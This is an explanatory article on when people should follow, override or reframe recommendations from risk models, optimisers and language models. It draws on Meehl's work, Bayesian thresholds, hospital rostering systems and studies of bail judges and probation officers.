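# When to Override an Automated Recommendation and When to Reframe the Problem

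## What does it mean to follow, override or reframe a recommendation?

Hospitals, courts, banks and waterworks use computer models to recommend decisions, such as which patient a nurse should call first, whether a judge should release a defendant before trial, or who should work on Sunday. A person usually makes the final decision. Following a recommendation means accepting it as the decision in that case. Overriding it means deciding that one case differently while leaving the model and its goal unchanged. Reframing the problem means changing what the model solves for in every case.

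A programme in North Carolina had opportunities to follow, override and reframe recommendations. Community Care of North Carolina (CCNC) runs teams of care managers for patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) reports that CCNC had more than 1.6 million members and could give intensive support to fewer than 1% of them at any time. From 2013, its teams could see each patient's predicted risk of a hospital stay in the next twelve months, among other indicators.

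A nurse works from a list of patients ranked by their risk of ending up in hospital. She follows the recommendation if she takes patients from the top. She overrides it if she moves one man up because he has told her that he is about to lose his home. Insurance claims do not show this, so it is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the person has and the model does not. She reframes the problem if she objects to ranking patients by risk, because some of those at highest risk will end up in hospital whatever a care manager does, while others further down would do much better with a little help.

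CCNC later adopted that last view and, in August 2015, began to score patients by "impactability", the spending that care management would be likely to save. By 2017 its teams gave priority to patients with a score above 200, meaning savings of $200 a month over six months, or about $1,200. This reframed the problem, because it changed what the model predicted for every patient. One could still object that a patient who would feel much better but cost just as much gets a low score.

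### How people's choices enter a recommendation

The simplest systems work in two steps. A model estimates how likely an outcome is, and the system then makes a recommendation based on whether the estimate is above or below a cut-off. The outcome that developers train the model to predict, such as a hospital stay within twelve months, is called its target. Often nobody has recorded what people care about, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. For example, they often use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

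Proxies can form a chain. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a company that sold car dealers the details of people who needed a loan. To supply better leads, its staff defined a good lead as someone a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the staff turned to credit scores. The scores came in mismatched ranges, and the project ended up with a yes-or-no target of whether a person's score was above 500. Each step had a practical reason but took the target further from the original aim.

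The cut-off is a separate choice, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, work through the case of a company that is hiring. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would be a good worker, *a* the loss from turning a good worker away and *b* the loss from hiring a bad one. The company does best if it follows this rule:

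hire when *p* ≥ *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is one half. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that analysts have commonly recommended one half, although the two errors are often not equally harmful. If missing a patient who needs help is nine times as bad as making a needless phone call, the same formula gives a cut-off of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

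*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes how some practitioners base the cut-off on the share of true cases the model must catch, rather than on costs, and accept the false alarms that follow. Others also consider staffing. The nurse-led programme in *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* set its cut-off at a risk score of 78%, partly because of care managers' capacity. A patient just below such a cut-off may need a nurse but be excluded because the programme has too few.

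An optimiser, by contrast, searches possible plans for the one that does best on an objective, the quantity that people have told it to make as large or as small as possible. It considers only plans that meet every constraint, a condition that must hold even if meeting it makes the result on the objective worse. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) sets out in full the optimiser that draws up staff rosters at the waterworks in Suita, Japan. One constraint is that at least one manager must be on duty each day. The waterworks would like to have two, so a day with only one adds a penalty to the objective, which the optimiser tries to keep small. The waterworks also decided that when no roster meets every constraint, the system should look for one that cuts into employees' weekly days off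 but meets the other constraints, including the minimum headcount.

People also choose the sizes of the penalties. In a published nurse-rostering problem included in *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning written preferences into optimisation problems, the penalty is 100 points for leaving a shift one nurse short and 1, 2 or 3 points for refusing a nurse's request. With those penalties, the optimiser will refuse up to thirty-three of the strongest requests to fill one place. If the penalty for a missing nurse were 10, it would still outweigh any single request, but the optimiser would refuse at most three of the strongest requests. *ASTOR* points out that other numbers would fit the same order of preferences.

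A language model that gives advice has no cut-off or objective that its user can read. Its answer depends on its training, on any instructions from the company that deploys it, and on the request. The user makes many of the choices when wording the request, sometimes without noticing. A nurse who asks which of two patients to call first will probably get an answer about those two, even if a third patient needs the call more.

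The omission can be harder to see. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, consider an analyst who asks a language model to write a prediction program for child protection. Staff deciding whether to investigate a report need to know the risk to the child if they do not. The records include both children whose families were not investigated and children whose families were investigated and received services. A program that learns from all the recorded outcomes will predict what happens under past screening decisions, so a child whom services kept safe will look like one who never needed them. The analyst can state the right target in the request. If the request leaves it out, the program will predict whatever target the language model supplies.

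Much of the choosing is over before a person sees any of these recommendations. A recruiter who approves a shortlist may never look at the applicants the system filtered out. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes this gap between authority and influence. An approval also doesn't prove that the recruiter followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess classify people by what they would have done if the recommendation had been different. A manager who would hire the applicant either way has ignored the system, even when the recommendation matches the decision.

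### Three faults, and the response that fits each

Suppose the nurse knows a woman with diabetes who ranks far down the list of hospital risk, and thinks the ranking is wrong. The nurse might mean three different things.

The record may be wrong, perhaps because last month's hospital stay is missing. The remedy is to correct the input and run the model again, and to override only if there is no time for that. The same problem can affect rosters. The Suita system reads public holidays from an input file, so if someone left one out, the optimiser would treat that date as an ordinary weekday and could assign part-time staff who are not supposed to work on holidays. Moving those staff by hand would correct their assignments, but the roster would still follow the wrong headcount rule for that date.

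The prediction may also be wrong even though the record is right. Suppose the woman's daughter used to sort her tablets and has just moved away. The nurse knows this but the model has no data on it, so an override is appropriate. The extreme form is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a rare and plain fact makes a prediction clearly wrong for one person. Many other errors can't be spotted in advance. If a model's percentages are accurate, one in ten of the patients with a 10% risk will go into hospital, and a nurse with no further facts cannot tell which. Her best course is to follow the recommendation, although it will sometimes turn out badly. When such errors are concentrated in one group of patients, developers can retrain the model on better data, which improves the predictions without changing the target.

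The record and the prediction may also both be right, and the woman may be unlikely to go into hospital this year. But a few visits would teach her to manage her insulin and could spare her years of damage, and a twelve-month target would not capture that benefit. This problem is misframed, meaning that its target, objective, constraints or options leave out something the people responsible would consider essential, so the appropriate response is to reframe it.

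Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, described a third kind of error, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". The first two, which statistics students learn, are finding an effect that is not there and missing one that is. In one of Kimball's examples, a researcher telephones a friend, a statistician, to ask how to test whether two correlations are equal. The friend recommends a standard method that works only for independent correlations. Much later, it emerges that the two correlations have a variable in common. Kimball attributed such errors to poor communication between the person with the problem and the person with the technique. A language model that answers a two-line request is in much the same position as the friend, because it may not have been told details that would change its recommendation.

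Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a misframed problem. Developers usually test a model against the same proxy they trained it on, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that a good result does not establish that the model predicts the outcome people care about. One example of a misframed problem is a widely used American algorithm that predicted health care spending as a stand-in for patients' needs.

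### Finding out more, or passing the case on

Often the nurse cannot yet tell whether there is a fault, or which one it is. She can then gather more information before she decides. CCNC's care managers do this routinely. Once they reach a patient, they ask about housing, transport, money and family support, none of which the score uses. Another question is worth the delay if the answer could change the decision and can arrive in time.

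She can also pass the case to someone who knows more or has more authority. She can take a doubt about medicines to a pharmacist, but a doubt about the cut-off should go to whoever set it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical software, makes a named owner responsible for setting the cut-off by weighing the burden of alerts against missed cases. Some rules require a second person. The European Union's AI Act, in the July 2026 wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, forbids users of remote biometric identification to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Designers can also let the system withhold its recommendation so that the person has to decide unaided, an option McLaughlin and Spiess include.

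### Why overriding and reframing cannot replace each other

Overriding changes one recommendation, while reframing changes all later ones. A hospital in Japan has done both with the same system. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that drafts a roster for each ward every four weeks. A head nurse who finds one shift unacceptable can override the draft by setting that shift by hand and letting the optimiser rearrange the rest. When nurses complained about the rosters in general, the developers reframed the problem for every later roster by changing the model. For example, where possible, it now places weekly rest days next to the leave that nurses request. Moving a cut-off for all patients is also reframing, because it changes how much weight each kind of error gets for everyone.

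Without the new rule, head nurses would have had to find and move the same rest days every four weeks. A misframed problem produces the same fault in every run, and overrides catch it only in the cases somebody examines. The nurse in North Carolina happened to know the woman with diabetes, but nobody will open the files of similar patients, because the ranking places them too low to be noticed. Places are also scarce, so moving one patient up pushes another down, and the nurse has only the ranking she distrusts to help her decide who that should be. Overriding a roster is no easier. When Suita's staff worked by hand, changing one assignment could break another requirement and start a new round of checks.

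Studies of hospital work make a related distinction between first-order problem-solving, which patches a problem so that the task can go on, and second-order problem-solving, which also deals with the cause. *Role of lean leadership in the lean maturity—second-order problem-solving relationship* accepts that nurses may need quick workarounds when patients cannot wait, but says that only second-order problem-solving improves the process. The law does not always provide for both. The EU's rule says that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system, but it does not list changing what the system predicts or optimises among the things they must be able to do.

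Reframing has the opposite weakness, which is that it takes a long time. People first have to agree on what they want, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that this conversation should begin before anyone looks at data. The technical work then takes more time. At Yamanashi, the developers spent about a year generating rosters, hearing what the head nurse found wrong with them and rewriting the model. CCNC started on its new approach in 2014, put the first scores into use in August 2015 and replaced them a year later. Under *ClinGuard*, a new model or policy invalidates the earlier calibration. Before the system may act on the cut-off again, the cut-off needs fresh evidence from a few hundred recorded cases for each unit, with independent clinicians reviewing a sample.

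A patient who is getting worse tonight cannot wait for a change to the model. The nurse has to handle that case by overriding the recommendation or calling a doctor, even if she is certain that the target is wrong. She should separately report her objection to the target to the people who can change the model, even when the override has worked, because the next list will not show the problem.

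## When is a person justified in overriding a single recommendation?

Private information may be a reason to override a recommendation, but many such reasons are weaker than they seem. Paul Meehl studied the problem in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and in a short paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). He compared two ways of predicting from facts about a person. A professional can weigh the facts in their head, or a formula can combine them using the results of past cases.

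*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes Meehl's broken-leg case. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anybody who knows about the leg will cut the estimate to almost zero. The table does not cover broken legs because they are so rare that its compilers may never have come across one.

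In the 1957 paper, Meehl identified four features that make it safe to drop the formula here. A broken leg is an objective fact that a doctor can confirm. Its effect is nearly certain. That effect does not depend on other factors, since a broken leg will keep a film lover at home as surely as anyone else. Getting from the fact to the prediction also requires no doubtful theory.

Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones. A formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of success, but the staff disagree for a speculative reason, such as that his cheerfulness hides a fear of getting better. Another psychologist might see no fear. Even if Jones is afraid, the fear may not stop him from recovering, or may do so only if his family encourages the fear. The link between the fear and his recovery also rests on a theory of personality that many psychologists reject. Meehl concluded that people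 should override the formula when a case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

### How strong the reason has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how good the staff's reason would need to be. The calculation is easiest in odds. A 0.75 chance of success means three successes for every failure among patients with Jones's score, or odds of 3 to 1. The effect of a new fact depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the fact is among the failures than among the successes with that score.

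new odds of success = 3 ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose that 40% of the failures have Jones's kind of fear, and 20% of the successes. The likelihood ratio is 2, so his odds of success fall to 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance. The staff are right that the fear is a bad sign, but they should still follow the formula. If only 10% of the successes have it, the ratio is 4 and his chance of success falls to about 43%, so failure is more likely. When the two possible errors are equally bad, the fear must be more than three times as common among failures as among successes to justify an override.

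The higher the formula's estimated probability of success, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. If the estimate is 0.9, the fact must be more than nine times as common among failures as among successes. If the estimate is 0.55, a ratio just above 1.2 is enough, so modest private information can justify an override when the recommendation was a close call.

If the errors are not equally bad, let *a* be the loss from refusing treatment to a patient who would have done well, and *b* the loss from treating one who will fail. The staff should override the recommendation to treat Jones if:

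likelihood ratio > 3 × *a* / *b*

The fact must be more than six times as common among failures as among successes if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a failed treatment, but only more than one and a half times as common if a failed treatment is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. For other scores, the formula's odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), replace the 3. This is equivalent to checking whether the revised probability has fallen below *b* / (*a* + *b*), the cut-off in the hiring example.

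Staff have grounds to override the recommendation for Jones if something about him, such as a weak heart, makes a failed treatment worse for him than for others. If they think the treatment is too dangerous for anyone with a 25% chance of failure, they want a different cut-off, which means reframing the problem.

Few people at a case conference will have these percentages, but they can still ask how many of the patients who did well had the same feature. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, explain why people tend not to ask this. After a bad outcome, people can nearly always find something that seems to have led to it, and they do not notice the many cases in which the same circumstances led to a different outcome.

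### How many exceptions there can be

If the formula's percentages are accurate, they also limit how many exceptions there can be. Suppose the staff override a group of patients who all have a score of 0.75 but of whom only 40% would succeed. The larger this group is, the better the remaining patients must do to bring the average up to 75%, and they cannot do better than all succeeding. If *f* is the share of patients in the overridden group, then:

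0.4*f* + (1 − *f*) ≥ 0.75, so *f* ≤ 0.25 / 0.6, or about 42%

The group can be that large only if every other patient succeeds. If the others succeed 80% of the time, the group can include only one patient in eight. By the same arithmetic, staff who override the prediction for more than half of the patients with this score must be making overall accuracy worse, however good their reasons sound.

The damage from poor overrides can be hard to notice. Suppose a worker overrides 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and the model would have been right in 60 of those 100. The overrides introduce 60 errors and correct 40, so total accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, and the worker has 40 successes to remember. If the model had been right in only 30 of the 100, the overrides would have raised accuracy by 4 points.

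### Checking a reason before acting on it

A worker cannot do these sums for every file, but can check the reason for an override in other ways.

The quickest thing to check is whether an input is wrong. If the worker has no time to correct it and run the model again, she has to judge how much the error matters. A wrong postcode may make no difference to a hospital-risk score, while a missing hospital stay may change it a lot. She should also check some of the recommendations she agrees with. If she looks for errors only when she dislikes the result, she will mostly find errors that support her own view.

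The person deciding can then ask whether the case is unlike those in the training data. For example, a model built on adults' records gives little guidance about a child. But professionals may claim too readily that their cases are special. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) responds to clinicians who say that a formula from elsewhere may not apply to their clinic. The clinic can compare its patients' backgrounds and diagnoses with those of the patients in the original studies. Unless the two groups are very different, a formula that was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places is unlikely to lose its whole advantage in one more. The staff's own judgement has the same weakness, because they also learned from other patients in other places.

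Cases can also become less like the training data over time. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. This casts doubt on all of an old model's recommendations, so it is a reason to update the model rather than override a recommendation for one patient.

Another question is whether the model already includes the fact. Suppose Jones would have had a 0.9 chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1, without his two earlier breakdowns. Breakdowns are three times as common among failures as among successes, so the formula reduces his odds to 3 to 1, and the staff see a 0.75 chance. If a doctor then reduces the odds by the same factor because of the breakdowns, the same evidence is counted twice and Jones's chance falls to 0.5.

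*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what economists call correlation neglect, the mistake of treating an AI recommendation as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. In the model, people who make this mistake still gain from the advice when little of the evidence overlaps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse than no advice would. With high overlap, leaving the decision to either the person or the AI alone is always better than having the person use the AI's advice. Someone who gives advice the same weight in every case does not adjust for these differences in overlap.

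A list of the model's inputs helps a worker judge whether the model already accounts for a fact, but the list is not enough. A credit model with no field for job loss may still use missed payments, which often follow job loss. The worker therefore needs to ask how much job loss changes the risk of default among people with the same score.

She can also ask whether most colleagues would agree. Everyone can see a broken leg, but only one person may see Jones's hidden fear. The fairest way to ask is to tell a colleague the fact without saying which decision it is meant to support. Disagreement is a strong warning, but colleagues can agree and still be wrong. Dawes and colleagues describe research on predicting violence in a psychiatric ward. Trained clinicians made the same judgements as untrained high school students, and a statistical method predicted better.

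The last check is how bad each error would be and whether anyone could undo it. If overriding the recommendation only delays Jones's treatment for a week while the staff learn more, *a* is small and a fairly weak reason is enough. If he would lose his place for good, the reason has to be much stronger.

When places are limited, the worker should also look at the people on the other side of the cut-off. Dawes did this on a committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He had found that a formula could remove 55% of the applicants the committee went on to reject, without removing any it accepted. The next year, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screening, but he also included any who had failed it and seemed to have a strength that their grades and test scores did not show. Nobody noticed, and none of these extra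 applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of a place. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

### Too many exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence on overrides in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989). They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they wrongly change more conclusions than they correct. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

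Their 1993 chapter describes two of the experiments. In one, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won an annual most valuable player award. They told participants, correctly, that 70% of the winners came from the team that finished higher in the league. Anyone who applied this rule every time would have got 14 answers right. Participants who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and those who knew a lot did even worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. In the other, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using personality test results. Their judgements were less accurate than the rule alone.

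Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this in only a few settings. Baseball awards from decades earlier also leave little room for private information like what a nurse learns from talking to a patient. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern among bail judges, who decide real cases.

A larger body of evidence compares formulas with professionals who make their own predictions. In his 1954 book, Meehl found about 20 such studies. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his warning that all but one of the studies under discussion involved predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula did clearly better in 64, the professionals did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 showed little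 difference. By "clearly better", they meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

In most of those studies, the professionals had all of the formula's data and more, so extra information did not usually produce better predictions, though it sometimes did. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard scoring system. The doctor may have noticed useful signs at the bedside that the system did not include. Dawes and colleagues add that its successor, APACHE-III, later beat such judgements about which patients would survive to leave hospital.

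Meehl proposed a way for people to test their own exceptions. Each time they want to override, they record how confident they are. Once the outcomes are known, they check how often they were right at each level of confidence and compare this with the formula's record on the same cases. Meehl thought such records should settle the matter, writing at the end of the 1954 book that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a doctor's "very sure" overrides beat the formula and her "fairly sure" ones do not, she should override only when she is very sure. Until someone has made this comparison, her confidence is little reason to override.

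Keeping a tally of hits and misses is mostly clerical work. Grove and Meehl suggest that a trainee or a supervised clerk could do it during normal work and look at the results after a few hundred cases. Small samples can mislead. With yes-or-no predictions, someone who overrode at random in cases where the model was right half the time would get at least 15 out of 25 right about one time in five, but at least 60 out of 100 right only about one time in 35.

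An override is harder to judge when it can hide the outcome that would have tested it. If the staff refuse Jones treatment, they will never learn whether he would have done well in it. Nurses who expect a patient to become violent may take precautions that prevent the violence, and then they can't tell whether their prediction was right. The record is most reliable when the outcome will occur and become known whatever anyone decides.

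When the same reason for an override keeps appearing in the record, Dawes and colleagues recommend adding it to the model. Developers can add even something as subjective as how much an interviewer liked an applicant, then test whether it predicts anything. Some reasons won't, but those that do will improve the predictions for everyone and reduce the need for overrides. People will still need to notice facts as rare as the professor's broken leg.

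### When nobody will learn the right answer

People often ask language models questions whose answers nobody can check later, such as which of two good suppliers to choose. There may then be no record of how often the model has been right, and no reliable starting figure like Jones's 0.75. A user can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes estimating a recommendation's epistemic warrant, or how far its support extends, by asking the model variations of the same question and seeing when its choice changes. Suppose a nurse asks which of two patients to call first. She could repeat the request word for word, then swap the order of the names or ask which patient can wait. Next, she could narrow the question by adding that both patients live alone. Finally, she could ask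 about a broader or related situation, such as home visits instead of calls. The point at which the choice first changes determines the recommendation's category.

| When the choice changes | Category | What the user still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| On repeating or rewording the question | No warrant | Whether there is any basis for relying on the recommendation |
| In a narrower version of the question | Conditional warrant | Which narrower version fits the case |
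| Only in a broader or related situation | Basic warrant | Whether the decision might extend beyond the original question |
| In none of the tests | Strong warrant | Whether the stakes call for further checks |

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 questions, each offering a choice between two options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the fewest recommendations with no warrant (25), and the small Llama 3.1 8B made the most (81). One question was whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets at a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets at one with 1,000. Two models reported 100% confidence in their choice, yet changed it both when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. In such a case, there is no stable recommendation to override, and the user should decide on other grounds.

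The tests are harder to validate than a forecast because there are no right answers to compare them with. Vardi and Sedoc therefore put each question to about 20 people and found that people tended to agree more when a recommendation had stronger warrant. The link was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But agreement does not show that an answer is right. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, although two of the models gave answers with strong warrant. In a separate test, experts wrote or checked 40 questions designed to fall into particular categories. The results matched the intended category for 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model.

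A model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model might never change its recommendations, which would give them all strong warrant. Using too few variations can also make the support for a recommendation look broader than it is. A good reason to override a recommendation therefore still holds when the recommendation has strong warrant.

A user with private information can add it to the request and ask again, which a fixed score does not allow. She should state it neutrally, since wording alone can change the answer. If the recommendation changes to the one she had in mind, she no longer needs to override it. If it stays the same, she still has to judge whether the fact is more like a broken leg or like Jones's hidden fear.

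### The objection that individuals are not classes

Some people reject the whole approach because it applies group rates to one person. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that each delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life, because "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial".

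Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but not that group rates are therefore useless. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner who has to play Russian roulette once. He can choose a revolver with one live round and five empty chambers, or one with five live rounds and one empty chamber. He will either live or die, but he would be foolish to think the choice makes no difference. The British statistician Bradford Hill made the related point in 1952 that if patients were too different to count, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either.

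Grove and Meehl concede one difficulty, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. Jones belongs to many groups, such as men of his age, people with his diagnosis and people with two breakdowns, and each has a different success rate. An override also relies on a group, usually a narrower one. Someone who predicts that the professor will stay at home has moved him from the group of keen filmgoers to the group of people with broken legs, whose behaviour everyone knows. The staff who doubt Jones want to move him to the group of patients who secretly fear recovery, for which nobody has figures.

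Recht gives a different explanation of why formulas win these comparisons. Researchers score both formulas and clinicians on their average accuracy. Suppose they sort people into groups with identical recorded data, and 75% of one group succeed. The best yes-or-no prediction for everyone in that group is success, which will be right 75 times in 100. A clinician who knows nothing more and predicts failure for 25 of the 100 at random will be right only about 62 or 63 times. Once people agree to judge predictions by averages, the best method has to be a statistical one, which Recht calls metrical determinism.

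The argument assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same data, so it does not rule out overrides based on information that only the clinician has. A broken leg, for example, puts a person in a smaller group for which the best prediction is different. Recht's stronger objection is that the scoring leaves out benefits that doctors and judges often consider, and that the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average. Jones may have a 75% chance of success and still prefer to refuse the treatment because it would leave him too ill to attend his daughter's wedding. The staff would then be right to override the recommendation, even if the prediction is accurate. But if the treatment makes nearly everyone ill for months and the model counts only recovery, the problem is misframed.

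## Do overrides improve decisions in practice?

In most of the studies that followed Meehl, the professional and the formula made separate predictions. Judges and probation officers today usually see the model's recommendation first and override it only in some cases, possibly those where they know something useful. Field studies have mostly found that these overrides make predictions worse on average. But a minority of people do predict better than the model, and staff at one child-protection hotline were less likely to follow a model's scores when the scores were wrong.

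### Why the effect is hard to measure

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. Of those 70, 9 miss a court date or commit a new offence, as do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge released. The judge's failure rate is therefore 12 out of 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate can't be known, because the 10 people whom only the algorithm would have released are in jail. It could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 10 would have missed court or reoffended, to 24%, if all of them would have.

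Filling the gap with data on similar defendants whom other judges released can be misleading. If judges know anything useful, they will have kept the riskier defendants in jail, so the people they released will make the algorithm's list look safer than it is. Employers have the same problem with applicants they turned down.

People may also override because their goals differ from those of the model's designers. A judge who thinks jail does great harm may release 95% of defendants when the algorithm recommends releasing 84%. More of her defendants will miss court or commit offences, even if she ranks them by risk exactly as the algorithm does. She overrides because she weighs the harm of jail against those outcomes differently, and anyone who only counts the bad outcomes would wrongly conclude that she predicts risk poorly.

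### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) avoided both problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention in the 16% of cases with the highest risk scores for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%.

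To separate skill from goals, the researchers hold the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. For each judge, they calculate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct means missing a court date or having a new arrest before the case ends, and each rate covers only released defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people gets a result of zero, because she still releases them in the algorithm's order. A positive result means that a judge's own ranking of defendants is worse than the algorithm's.

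The court's records give the misconduct rate among defendants the judge released, but the algorithm would release some people she jailed, so the researchers have to estimate its rate. They use the court's rota, which assigns cases from the same shift and period to judges largely by chance, so the judges see similar mixes of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and their records show how that group behaves when free. Where no judge does this, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this for a range of risk scores to get the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate.

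In both the working paper and the published article, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. In the working paper, misconduct rates among defendants released by the judges were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the margin of error on this figure is nearly 28 points either way.

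Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 15.9% of those released went on to commit misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had gone free. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the number of people who committed misconduct from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants. Jail did prevent some misconduct, but the judges would have prevented more by jailing the same number of people at random.

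These findings depend on how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes. If they had assumed only that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about the remaining defendants. Under that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

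Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode at about the same rate as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree had no statistically significant link to performance. The only background characteristic with a clear link was previous work as a police officer, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

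The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, to estimate how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits to those inputs and ignored everything else. The two groups' predicted decisions were about equally good, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. Private information made the better judges' actual decisions better than these predictions and the weaker judges' decisions worse.

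Both groups of judges had much the same information and usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with a violent charge or a warning from the pretrial officer, both of which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require money for bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

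Weaker judges also reacted to other defendants' cases. After they handled a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such an arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and about 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges' defendants would have lower misconduct rates even if the judges were no better at telling who was dangerous. The "better" group is also loosely defined, since it includes every judge whose estimated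 probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

A judge's willingness to override can change with the circumstances, though *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) notes that most studies treat it as a fixed trait. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the case went badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Defendant misconduct changed little, so overriding less did not noticeably improve outcomes.

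### Probation officers who raised the risk level

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores a person on 15 factors and assigns one of four risk levels. The level determines how closely an officer supervises the person. Officers may change the level with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 259,571 people and found that officers had changed the level for 10.6% of them. About 99% of these changes raised the level.

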